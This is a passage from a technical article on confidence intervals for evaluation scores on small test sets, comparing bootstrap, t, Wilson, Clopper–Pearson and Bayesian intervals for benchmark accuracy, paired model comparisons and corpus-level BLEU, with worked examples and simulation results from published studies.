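No method can solve this problem in general. Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that if the scores could come from any distribution with a finite mean, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for the mean must give intervals too wide to be useful. This is because the population might contain a value large enough to determine the mean but so rare that hardly any test set would include it.

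Marks on a fixed scale escape the theorem because no single value can be that extreme. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, which extends

range × √(ln(40)/(2n))

either side of the observed score. For marks from 0 to 100 and n = 20, that is 30.4 points. The evaluator with no failures would report 59.6 to 100 instead of 90 ± 0. For the test set with two failures, the interval is 51.6 to 100, twice as long as the exact interval for marks that can only be 90 or 10.

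## Few units: why the intervals come out too narrow

With few units, the usual bootstrap intervals are too narrow even when the scores are symmetrically distributed. If the marks for 10 translations come from a normal distribution, a nominal 95% normal-approximation interval will miss the true score on nearly 10% of test sets, about twice as often as it should.

### Two causes

The bootstrap standard error of an average is √((n − 1)/n) times s/√n, so it is 5% too small with 10 units and 11% too small with five. Hesterberg calls this "narrowness bias."

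The multiplier is a bigger problem. A multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the evaluator knows the standard error exactly, and with 10 normally distributed marks, s is typically off by about 23%. The overestimates don't make up for the underestimates. The interval lies entirely above the true score on 0.8% of test sets when the estimated standard error is 23% too large, and on 6.6% when it is 23% too small. These rates average 3.7%, well above the intended 2.5%.

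Hesterberg calculated the combined effect of both errors for normally distributed scores:

| Units | Bootstrap standard error divided by s/√n | 1.96 divided by the t multiplier | Misses on each side (should be 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 3.6% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 3.0% |
| 80 | 0.994 | 0.985 | 2.8% |

Two-sided coverage is therefore about 85% with five units, 90% with 10 and 93% with 20. With 10 units, the multiplier alone would raise the miss rate on each side from 2.5% to 4.1%, and narrowness bias adds another 0.7 percentage points. With n units, where n is about 20 or more, the miss rate on each side exceeds 2.5% by roughly 20/n percentage points.

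These miss rates are for the interval θ̂ ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. If the bootstrap distribution is close to normal, the percentile and half-width intervals have nearly the same limits, so they miss about as often. The percentile interval does slightly worse because a small sample from a symmetrical population is usually a little skewed by chance, and the percentile limits follow that skew. The half-width interval, which is centered on the observed score, averages the skew out.

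Narrowness bias can be much worse when a program resamples separately within groups, because the bias then depends on the size of each group, not the total sample size. The UK's Department of Work and Pensions, where Hesterberg taught a bootstrap course, wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating that had two people in each group. The bootstrap standard error would have been √(1/2) times the correct size, or about 29% too small, however many groups there were. An evaluator who resamples within benchmark categories of two questions each would have the same problem.

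### Formulas for small samples, the bootstrap for large ones

The bootstrap needs a sample that looks like the population, and small samples often don't. Many people nevertheless use the bootstrap when they have little data and formulas when they have a lot, which Hesterberg calls "backward". Textbooks do warn, however, that formulas relying on the central limit theorem need a large sample.

For an average, the ordinary t interval, θ̂ ± t × s/√n, corrects both causes of narrowness, which the percentile interval leaves uncorrected. The percentile interval does partly correct for skewness, and this matters more as n grows, because quadrupling the number of units cuts the one-sided error from narrowness to a quarter but only halves the error from skewness. Hesterberg found that for an exponential population, the percentile interval is more accurate than the t interval only with 35 or more units.

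The percentile interval has no such advantage if the scores are symmetrical. Owen describes a 2023 study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues that compared intervals on 2,400 numerical integration tasks, where the estimates were nearly symmetrical but had heavy tails. They counted a method as failing a task if fewer than 927 of 1,000 intervals contained the true value. The percentile interval failed 1,698 tasks, the bootstrap-t failed 81 and the plain t interval failed three.

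The t interval with a bootstrap standard error extends some of this benefit to metrics such as F1 and BLEU. Hesterberg suggests that students compute both this interval and the percentile interval. If the two are similar, both are probably acceptable. If they differ, the t interval is preferable when n is small, and the percentile interval is preferable when the data are skewed. This advice doesn't settle the choice for a test set that is both small and skewed. For the smallest samples, he suggests that it may be better to assume a particular family of distributions than to bootstrap.

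### Two repairs

A symmetric interval needs a larger multiplier and a correction for narrowness bias:

θ̂ ± t × √(n/(n − 1)) × SE_boot

For an average, this is the ordinary t interval, apart from simulation noise. With 10 normally distributed scores, replacing 1.96 with t but leaving out the square root still reduces the misses on each side from 4.8% to 3.0%. For other metrics, the square root is a reasonable approximation.

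The same correction works on a half-width that a program has already printed. Multiplying it by (t/1.96) × √(n/(n − 1)) makes it 22% larger with 10 units and 10% larger with 20. For the 20 translated sentences, four of which scored 50, the half-width grows from 7 to 7.7 and the interval becomes 74.3 to 89.7.

Stretching a percentile interval in this way would make it depend on the scale. Hesterberg avoids this by moving the cut-off points instead, which gives what he calls the expanded percentile interval. In a roughly normal bootstrap distribution, a limit at t × s/√n from the centre is √(n/(n − 1)) × t bootstrap standard errors away. The share of resample scores beyond that point is

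α′/2 = Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t)

with Φ as in the BCa formula. With 10 units, t is 2.262 and the square root is 1.054, so the limit is 2.384 standard errors away and α′/2 is 0.86%. The program reports the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles of the resample scores instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th.

| Units | t multiplier | Widening factor for a half-width | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
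| 5 | 2.776 | 1.58 | 0.10 | 99.90 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 99.14 |
| 20 | 2.093 | 1.10 | 1.59 | 98.41 |
| 40 | 2.023 | 1.05 | 2.03 | 97.97 |
| 80 | 1.990 | 1.02 | 2.26 | 97.74 |

Hesterberg's data on 10 half-hours of television, which average 9.21 minutes of commercials, show the size of the change. The percentile interval is 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, and the normal-approximation interval is almost the same, at 8.39 to 10.03. The ordinary t interval is wider, at 8.21 to 10.21, and the expanded percentile interval would be roughly 8.2 to 10.2.

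The expanded interval adds no correction for bias or skewness, but its extra length still helps when scores are skewed. In Hesterberg's simulations with an exponential population, it did better than the ordinary t interval with seven or more units. It approaches the ordinary percentile interval as n grows. For the exponential population, it needs 2,235 units to bring the miss rate on each side within 10% of the intended rate, compared with 2,383 for the percentile interval.

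The expanded percentile interval also needs more resamples, because its limits lie further out in the tails. Hesterberg recommends 15,000 resamples for an ordinary percentile interval. By the same standard, the expanded interval needs about 44,000 with 10 units and about 400,000 with five. With 1,000 resamples and five units, the lower limit would be about the lowest resample score.

Moving the cut-offs may not change the interval for data with only a few distinct values. For the 20 sentences, the 1.59th and 98.41st percentiles fall on the same scores as the original cut-offs, so the expanded interval is still 74 to 88.

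With five or fewer units, no choice of percentiles can give 95% coverage, because a resample average can't fall outside the range of the marks in the test set. If the population is symmetrical, each mark has an even chance of being above the true score, so all five marks fall on the same side of it in 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25% of test sets. Any interval made from resample averages misses the true score on those test sets, so its coverage can't exceed 93.75%, or 87.5% with four units. The t interval has no such ceiling because it can extend beyond the marks.

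Other repairs change the resampling. The program can draw n − 1 units instead of n, or leave out one unit at random and draw n from the remaining n − 1, a method Hesterberg calls the bootknife. Either change removes the narrowness bias for an average and can be used with any metric. When resampling within groups, the program makes the same change in each group. An evaluator still needs the t multiplier, or moved cut-offs, to allow for uncertainty in the standard error.

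### How often the intervals fail

These calculations cover averages of scores from one or two convenient distributions. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj ran a broader comparison, with seven sample sizes from 4 to 256 and six statistics: the mean, median, standard deviation, 5th percentile, 95th percentile and correlation. Their seven distributions ranged from the normal and uniform to the log-normal, which has a very long right tail. They drew 10,000 samples for each combination and reported results for B = 1,000 bootstrap resamples.

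The correlation was tested on only one distribution, a two-variable normal, and each of the other five statistics on all six remaining distributions. That makes 31 pairings, or 62 cases at each sample size, counting 90% and 95% intervals separately.

Zrimšek and Štrumbelj measured how much information a reader loses by believing the nominal coverage when the actual coverage is different. Their "liberal" limit on that loss allows a 95% interval coverage between 92.4% and 97.3%. The table gives the share of two-sided cases in which each method fell outside the liberal range.

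| Method | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units | 128 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 77% | 63% | 32% | 13% |
| Normal-approximation | 76% | 56% | 29% | 13% |
| Basic | 94% | 85% | 79% | 68% |
| BCa | 69% | 63% | 35% | 11% |
| Bootstrap-t | 81% | 76% | 66% | 61% |
| Double bootstrap | 58% | 52% | 10% | 3% |

At 16 units, narrowness alone is enough to cause a failure. For the mean of 16 normally distributed scores, a normal-approximation interval has coverage of about 92.3%, just below the liberal limit. At 32 units, coverage is nearly 94%, so the many failures there must come mostly from skewed distributions and difficult statistics. Over all sample sizes, the percentile interval failed 82% of the time for the standard deviation, 49% for the mean and 19% for the median.

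The double bootstrap, which adjusts the percentiles by testing the interval on resamples, did best overall, failing in 33% of cases. It had the fewest failures at every size except four units. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj recommend it as a single method for general use. They concede that it can do badly with four or eight units, but consider samples that small of little relevance to most practitioners. With 16 units, however, it still failed in more than half of the cases.

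For means alone, the ordinary t interval was competitive with the double bootstrap at small n. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj compared the two on 36 combinations of distribution and one-sided limit at each sample size and counted the clear wins. With four units, the t interval had eight clear wins and the double bootstrap had four. The double bootstrap led by 13 to eight with 16 units and by 14 to three with 32, and the t interval had no clear wins from 64 units upwards. This agrees with Hesterberg's advice about when to use formulas.

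### Bootstrap-t and BCa on small samples

The bootstrap-t, which takes its multipliers from t statistics computed on the resamples, failed least often for means, at 17%. The double bootstrap failed 25% of the time, and the percentile, normal-approximation, basic and BCa intervals each failed 46% to 49% of the time. The bootstrap-t's poor overall record comes from other statistics, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, for which it failed every two-sided case.

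BCa, which moves the percentile cut-offs to correct for bias and skewness, failed in every case with four units and in 89% of cases with eight. These figures leave out the correlation and the two extreme percentiles, so they are not directly comparable with the table. BCa is in theory more accurate than the percentile interval in large samples, but it does not correct either cause of narrowness.

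Owen lists large-sample formulas for the coverage error of each method when the statistic is an average. Each formula has terms for skewness and kurtosis (roughly, how heavy the tails are), plus a constant. The constant is −3.35 for the normal-approximation, percentile and BCa intervals, and zero for Student's t and the bootstrap-t. For normally distributed scores, the other terms are zero, so BCa has no skewness to correct and loses as much coverage as the percentile interval.

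Owen's 2025 simulations, with 2 to 20 units, confirm this. BCa's coverage was too low in every setting except a uniform distribution, where it was close to 95%. On normally distributed scores, BCa was clearly worse than the t interval. When the scores were symmetrical but heavy-tailed, its coverage had barely passed 90% by 20 units, and the t interval did best.

Skewed scores are harder for both. With 10 units from an exponential population, Owen found coverage of 87.7% for BCa, 90.0% for the t interval and 94.2% for the bootstrap-t. The bootstrap-t intervals were on average 41% longer than the t intervals. Owen's version with beta-distributed weights reached 93.1% coverage and was only 14% longer than the t interval.

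There is no generally accepted rule for how much extra length a point of coverage is worth. Owen tried several scoring formulas on these results, and some favoured methods with clearly inadequate coverage. He judges the t interval's 90% coverage unacceptably low when other methods get closer to 95% without excessive length. He also rules out BCa for means of small samples. The bootstrap-t calls for caution because Zrimšek and Štrumbelj found that its limits for means were on average more than five times as far from the exact limits as those of the normal-approximation interval.

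*Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) aims to reduce the computation the bootstrap-t needs when a metric is slow to compute. It recommends about 39 resamples, with three to five second-level resamples of each, which requires fewer than 250 computations of the metric. In a simulated queue, the method's coverage stayed close to the nominal level, while that of the benchmark methods fell well below it. Its intervals were noticeably wider with few second-level resamples, because the estimate of the standard error was then very noisy.

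### Why search engine scores gave better results

Soboroff judged the percentile interval much more favourably. He used eight collections of search topics from TREC and NTCIR, two long-running series of search evaluations, with 691 submitted runs in total. A run is one system's output for all the topics in a collection. His measures included mean average precision and the precision of the first 10 results.

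For each run, Soboroff treated the observed topic scores as the whole population and their average as the true score. He drew 1,000 samples of the same size with replacement, computed an interval from each and counted how many of the intervals contained that average. The t, percentile and BCa intervals had average coverage of 94% to 95%. He recommends the t interval for people with statistical software and the percentile interval as an equivalent for everyone else.

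Soboroff's results differ from those of Zrimšek and Štrumbelj partly because he had more units, with 50 topics in the smallest collections and 150 in the largest. For normally distributed scores, narrowness would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94.2% with 50 units and 94.7% with 150, which is almost exactly what he found. His "standard" interval also uses Student's t, while Zrimšek and Štrumbelj's normal-approximation interval uses 1.96 bootstrap standard errors.

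His test was also easier because all his statistics were averages of topic scores, most of them on a scale from 0 to 1, which excludes the extreme values of a log-normal distribution. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj included standard deviations and extreme percentiles, which caused many of the failures they found.

Using the observed scores as the population makes the test even easier. If one topic in 500 gives a very unusual score, a collection of 50 topics will probably contain no such topic, so Soboroff's artificial population will lack that score too. Every score in that population makes up at least 2% of it, so each has at least a 64% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. His experiment therefore provides little evidence about rare scores that an evaluator has never seen.

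Soboroff mostly judged coverage across many runs, while Zrimšek and Štrumbelj counted individual failures. In Soboroff's main example run, the t interval had 91.9% coverage, which would fail the liberal criterion, and the percentile interval had 94%. With 1,000 samples, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points or slightly more, so a single run can't reliably show which method is better.

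The exceptions in his data were runs that scored zero on most topics, and their coverage was sometimes far below 95%. If a run scores above zero on only two of 50 topics, 13% of samples contain neither topic, and the interval shrinks to a point, as it did for the 20 translations when a test set contained no failures. If the run scores above zero on only one topic, this happens in 36% of samples.

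Soboroff's bootstrap-t intervals had coverage of only about 90%, although this method did best for averages in the other simulations. He describes taking the critical values from Student's t distribution, whereas the usual method takes them from the resampled t statistics, so his result may not apply to the usual bootstrap-t.

The simulations by André and colleagues help reconcile the two studies, because they used realistic scores and samples as small as 10. One of their metrics was the Dice score, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well a system's outline of an organ or tumour overlaps with a reference outline. For the average Dice score of 10 images, the t interval typically had 92.5% coverage and the bootstrap intervals had 88% to 89%. With normally distributed scores, coverage would have been 95% for the t interval and about 90% for the normal approximation. With 50 images, BCa was as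 reliable as the t interval and the percentile interval was nearly as reliable, which is consistent with Soboroff's results.

The number of units needed depended on the metric. To reach 92.5% coverage, the percentile interval typically needed about 25 images for the average Dice score, but about 75 for a measure of the distance between the two outlines. The distance scores were more skewed, and across their segmentation metrics, André and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the skewness of the scores and a measure of how slowly coverage approached 95%.

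## Pass-or-fail scores on small benchmarks

Many benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so the observed score is the share of right answers. If k of the n answers are right, each draw in a resample picks a right answer with probability k/n, so the number of right answers in a resample follows the binomial distribution with n draws and probability k/n. This distribution can be calculated exactly from k and n, as with the earlier translations that scored either 90 or 10, so drawing 10,000 resamples only adds simulation noise.

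Scores on fresh test sets also follow a binomial distribution, with the model's true accuracy θ in place of k/n. The only unknown is θ, and the bootstrap replaces it with the observed score. This works badly near 0% and 100%, because the standard error of an accuracy, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), shrinks to zero as θ approaches either value. If a model happens to do very well on a small test, its score will therefore also appear very precise.

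### Nine right out of ten

Suppose a model gets nine of ten questions right. All ten answers are right in 34.9% of resamples, nine in 38.7%, eight in 19.4%, seven in 5.7% and six or fewer in 1.3%. The 2.5th percentile is seven right answers and the 97.5th is ten, so the percentile interval is 70% to 100%. The half-width interval extends half that length, 15 points, on each side of the observed score, from 75% to 105%. The bootstrap standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or 9.5 points, so the normal-approximation interval is 71.4% to 108.6%.

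If the model gets all ten right, all three intervals shrink to a single point, 100%, as they did for the translations without failures. Replacing 1.96 with a larger t multiplier makes no difference, because the standard error is zero.

A model with a true accuracy of 90% gets ten out of ten on 34.9% of test sets, and all three intervals miss on every one of them. They also miss when the model gets five or fewer right, which happens on 0.2% of test sets. Coverage is therefore 65.0% for each of the three. (With six right answers, the percentile and half-width intervals end exactly at 90%. Counting those test sets as misses would lower their coverage to 63.9%.)

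A model with true accuracy θ has a θⁿ chance of a perfect score on n questions. To keep perfect scores alone from causing misses more often than the intended 2.5% on that side, a test needs at least 36 questions if the true accuracy is 90%, 72 if it is 95% and 368 if it is 99%. The required number rises with accuracy, and no single number is enough for every model.

Anglin simulated tests of classifiers with a true accuracy of 95%. With ten items, coverage was 40% for the normal-approximation formula and 38% for the percentile interval. With 20 items, it was 66% for both. When the percentile interval missed, it was usually too high, so it made classifiers look better than they were.

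### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, changes one thing in the normal approximation. It calculates the standard error from each candidate value of θ instead of from the observed score, and keeps every θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ z × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the model with ten out of ten, a true accuracy of 80% would give a standard error of 12.6 points, so a perfect score is only 1.6 standard errors away, and 80% stays in the interval. A true accuracy of 70% is 2.1 standard errors away and drops out. Solving the inequality for θ gives the limits

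(θ̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is the score the model would have with z² extra answers, half of them right. Since z² is 3.84, this adds almost two right answers and almost two wrong ones. For nine right answers out of ten, the centre is 78.9% and the interval is 59.6% to 98.2%.

Agresti and Coull simplified the idea in 1998. Their interval adds two right answers and two wrong ones, then uses the ordinary formula, which gives 57.1% to 100.1% for nine out of ten. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity, although it can run slightly past 100%, as it does here.

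The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly, with no normal approximation. Its lower limit is the θ at which a model would get k or more right 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the θ at which a model would get k or fewer right 2.5% of the time:

- **Lower limit:** Σ C(n, j) θʲ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summing over j from k to n
- **Upper limit:** Σ C(n, j) θʲ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summing over j from 0 to k

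If all n answers are right, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. The exact interval given earlier for the test set with two bad translations out of 20 was a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate, converted to marks.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true accuracies are plausible before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the distribution after the test is

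Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1)

and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The prior has the same effect as one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the Clopper–Pearson limits are also Beta percentiles, but with the prior removed. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). This makes the Clopper–Pearson interval the wider of the two.

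The table compares these intervals with the three bootstrap constructions. The last two columns give exact results for a model with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on ten questions.

| Interval | 9 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right | Coverage | Interval too high / too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-approximation | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% | 65.0% | 34.9% / 0.2% |
| Percentile | 70% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 65.0% | 34.9% / 0.2% |
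| Half-width | 75% to 105% | 100% to 100% | 65.0% | 34.9% / 0.2% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% | 93.0% | 0% / 7.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% | 98.7% | 0% / 1.3% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% | 93.0% | 0% / 7.0% |

The Wilson interval's 93.0% coverage is much better than 65.0%, but it misses only by being too low, which happens whenever the model gets seven or fewer right. This is the safer kind of error for a team deciding whether a model is good enough to release, but it still falls short of Hesterberg's standard of 2.5% misses on each side.

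Wilson's coverage also jumps as the true accuracy changes, because only 11 scores are possible on ten questions. The interval for seven right answers ends at 89.2%, so it contains a true accuracy of 89% but not 90%. Coverage at 89% is 98.2%. When the true accuracy is 98.3%, only the interval for a perfect score contains it, and coverage is 84%. Anglin tested true accuracies from 50% to 95% on tests of 10 to 250 items and found that Wilson coverage was lowest, at 89%, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. Agresti–Coull coverage never fell below 92.5%.

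Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true accuracy, but its intervals are wider. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative and recommend Wilson or the Beta interval. Anglin calls the extra width modest and leaves the choice to the analyst. The guarantee seems worth a few points of width when a release depends on the result, but Wilson's shorter intervals are probably more useful in a table that compares many models.

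Anglin also repairs the bootstrap by adding one right answer and one wrong answer to the data before resampling. With nine out of ten correct, the program draws 12 answers from a set with ten right and two wrong, and the percentile interval becomes 58.3% to 100%. With ten out of ten, the interval is 75% to 100% instead of a single point. For a true accuracy of 90%, the repair raises coverage on ten questions from 65.0% to 98.7%. Adding two answers of each kind overcorrects, and most misses are then on the low side. The repaired bootstrap has no clear advantage over a formula for plain accuracy, but it can also handle metrics such as F1.

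### How Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals

Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single model's results on test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracies from a uniform distribution between 0% and 100%. They used 10,000 bootstrap resamples for each test set. Coverage was well below the nominal level for both the normal-approximation and percentile intervals. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to the nominal level at all four sizes.

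They also compared coverage with average width. An evaluator could in principle make up for poor coverage by computing a 99% interval and treating it as a 95% one. But the formula and the bootstrap needed wider intervals than the other methods to reach the same coverage, because raising the nominal level does not widen an interval of zero width.

Perfect and zero scores explain most of the shortfall in coverage. When true accuracies are uniformly distributed, every number of right answers from 0 to n is equally likely. On ten questions, 2 of the 11 possible scores are 0 and 10, so 18% of test sets give an interval of zero width. The normal-approximation interval's average coverage is about 77%, but it is 94% on the test sets with at least one right and one wrong answer. On 100 questions, the two extreme scores make up 2% of test sets, which accounts for most of the gap between the average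 coverage of 92.5% and the nominal 95%.

The size of the failure therefore depends on how often models get every question right or every question wrong, which does happen on real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for models' first attempts at the 15 questions of a 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and some of the formula and bootstrap intervals had zero width.

A more serious objection is that the experiment drew its true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is exactly the prior that the Bayesian Beta interval assumes. The interval's average coverage therefore has to be 95% for any number of questions. Among simulated models that got nine out of ten, 95% have true accuracies inside the Beta interval for that score, and the same holds for every other score. The Beta interval's good result confirms that the program was working, but it is not evidence that the method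 suits real models. This objection doesn't apply to the Wilson interval, which uses no prior.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior by keeping the uniform prior in the analysis but drawing the true accuracies from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Beta intervals were then too wide, so their coverage was too high, though this effect shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. In an extreme case with three questions, the Beta interval contains 50% whatever the model scores, so its coverage is 100% when the true accuracy is 50%.

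They also simulated 3,000 test sets at each of three fixed true accuracies (50%, 80% and 95%) and reported much the same behaviour. Fixing the accuracy is the fairer test because an evaluator has one particular model, not a random draw from a population of models. Exact calculation supports their ranking of the methods, but it also shows that the better methods don't always reach 95% coverage. On ten questions with a true accuracy of 95%, coverage is 91.4% for both the Wilson and Beta intervals and 40.0% for the normal-approximation formula.

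The Beta interval can miss the true accuracy of very strong models. Its upper limit after ten correct answers out of ten is 99.8%, so on a ten-question test it never contains a true accuracy of 99.9%. One remedy is to report the highest-density interval, which is the shortest interval that holds 95% of the Beta distribution. After the same perfect score, it runs from 76.2% to 100%.

### Two models on the same questions

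When models A and B answer the same questions, each question has one of four outcomes: both models are right, only A is right, only B is right, or neither is. The difference in accuracy depends only on the questions where exactly one model is right.

Suppose that on a 20-question test, model A correctly answers four questions that model B gets wrong, and B correctly answers none that A gets wrong. A is then 20 percentage points ahead. The normal-approximation and half-width intervals for the difference both run from 2.5 to 37.5 points, and the percentile interval runs from 5 to 40. All three exclude zero. Yet if the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that got each of those four questions right, and the same model would get all four right 12.5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. The percentile interval can't include a lead for B,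 because resampling only draws from the observed questions and B did better than A on none of them.

Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method for such comparisons. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation between the models' answers. The accuracies have uniform priors, and the correlation's prior favours positive values because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. The program weights each combination by how well it predicts the four counts, redraws combinations in proportion to their weights, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the difference in accuracy. In their simulations, this method's coverage was close to nominal, while that of all the non-Bayesian methods they tried fell far short on small tests.

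The matching-prior objection also applies here, because the simulated data came from the same model that the analysis assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage still approached the nominal level at least as quickly as that of the paired normal-approximation interval. With fixed accuracies, the two methods did about equally well when the models were equally accurate, and the Bayesian method was more reliable when the models' accuracies were far apart. As a simpler option, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing from each model's Beta distribution separately and subtracting one draw from the other. This ignores the pairing and usually gives a wider interval.

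Their comparison left out a simple formula that Arawjo later tested. Bonett and Price's interval, from 2012, adds one question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. If a and b are the original counts of such questions, let p = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and q = (b + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is

p − q ± 1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²)/(n + 2))

For the 20 questions above, this interval runs from −2.3 to 38.6 points, which includes zero. If the two models had agreed on every question, the bootstrap intervals would all have zero width, but this interval would extend about 12.6 points on either side of zero.

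In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett and Price's interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. The simulations included lopsided cases like the one above, in which one model wins nearly all the deciding questions. None of the bootstrap intervals reached nominal coverage on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 questions. Arawjo used only 300 replicates for the paired intervals. A coverage estimate of 95% from 300 trials has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so small differences in worst-case coverage may be noise.

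Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, probably because fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the data well as the number of questions grows, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. Bonett and Price's formula doesn't have this problem, and it seems the better default for comparing two models on the same questions.

### Reporting practice in 2026

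Researchers still use percentile intervals on small pass-or-fail tests. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, tested a cheap way of adjusting a language model on 45 questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They used the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and printed the result after a ± sign. The original model scored 22.2%, their main method 28.9% and a more expensive method 31.1%, each ± 13.33 points.

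The figure is the same each time because scores on 45 questions move in steps of 2.2 points, and 13.33 points is six questions. For the original model, which got ten right, the percentile interval runs from 11.1% to 35.6%. It extends 13.3 points above the score but only 11.1 below, so ±13.33 is accurate only on the upper side. The Wilson interval is similar, at 12.5% to 36.3%. The choice of interval matters little with 45 questions and a score well away from 0% and 100%.

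The width of the intervals matters more, because every printed interval includes the score of about 25% that guessing would get on GPQA's four-option questions. Cohen and colleagues name GPQA as one of the two benchmarks where their method's gain over the original model is clearest, but the gain is three questions. Even if their method had won three questions and lost none, one model would win all three 25% of the time if the two were equally good. On the 5,000 problems of their mathematics benchmark, the bootstrap gives ± 1.26 points for the original model and the ordinary formula gives ± 1.27.

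Other evaluators have switched to Wilson intervals. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports them because several of its proportions are close to 0 or 1, but warns that they are too narrow when repeated trials share a prompt. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, offers Wilson intervals for accuracy and exact-match scores, along with percentile and BCa bootstraps.

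None of the binomial formulas fits a test that averages several runs of each question. *scBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of single-cell biology data, has 394 tasks and runs each model three times on each. A task's score can then be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and *scBench* uses an ordinary t interval on the 394 averages. Entering all 1,182 runs into the Wilson formula would treat three attempts at one task as three separate tasks. The t interval is reasonable with 394 tasks, but *scBench* also applies it to subsets of them, and a small subset with uniformly perfect scores would again produce an interval of zero width.

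The n for a score can also be much smaller than the data set. Recall depends only on the relevant texts, so if 10% of a 300-text test set is relevant, n is 30. For a classifier that finds 88% of those 30, Anglin calculates a normal-approximation interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. To estimate a recall of 90% to within 5 points with the Agresti–Coull interval, an evaluator needs 145 relevant texts, which means labelling about 1,450 texts if 10% are relevant.

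## Corpus-level metrics and sentences that are not independent

The formulas for pass-or-fail scores need a right-or-wrong mark for every unit. BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set and has no unit scores to average, so evaluators usually bootstrap it. The bootstrap can be unreliable on small test sets because the BLEU formula is unstable when counts are low. Sentences from the same document can also resemble each other, which makes any interval based on resampled sentences too narrow.

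### The BLEU formula and how to resample it

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, defined the precision pₙ as the share of n-grams in the translation that also occur in a reference translation. Repeated words earn credit only as often as they occur in one reference. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", a translation consisting of "the" seven times has a word precision of 2/7. The score combines the precisions for one to four words:

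BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of translations that are too short. If c is the total length of the translations and r the total length of the references, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the four precisions are 54.4%, 26.6%, 14.9% and 8.7%, and BP is 1, so BLEU is 20.8.

Papineni and colleagues calculate both the precisions and the penalty from corpus totals. A separate penalty for each sentence would punish small differences in the length of short sentences too harshly. A bootstrap program has to keep this order of operations:

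1. For each sentence, store ten numbers: the length of the translation, the length of the closest reference, the four counts of matching n-grams and the four counts of all n-grams.
2. Draw n sentences with replacement and add up each of the ten numbers.
3. Compute BLEU once from the ten totals.

The Moses script and SacreBLEU's *bleu.py* both use stored counts like these. Averaging the BLEU scores of the redrawn sentences instead would produce an interval for mean sentence-level BLEU, which is a different metric from corpus BLEU.

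### Resamples without a matching 4-gram

BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so one precision of zero makes the score zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. Koehn notes that it is common for single sentences, which often contain no matching 4-gram. For a small test set, the frequency of zero scores lies between these two cases.

Suppose a weak system translates 20 sentences of 20 words each, with precisions of 50%, 20% and 5% for 1-grams, 2-grams and 3-grams. Only three of its 340 4-grams match, each in a different sentence. Its BLEU score is 8.15. About 3.9% of resamples contain none of those three sentences, and the Moses script gives these resamples a score of 0. By default, SacreBLEU smooths the score by replacing the zero count with half a match, and a second zero count would become a quarter of a match. SacreBLEU still gives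 0 if no words match or, by default, if the translations are so short that they contain no 4-grams.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table assumes that the other three precisions are the same in every resample.

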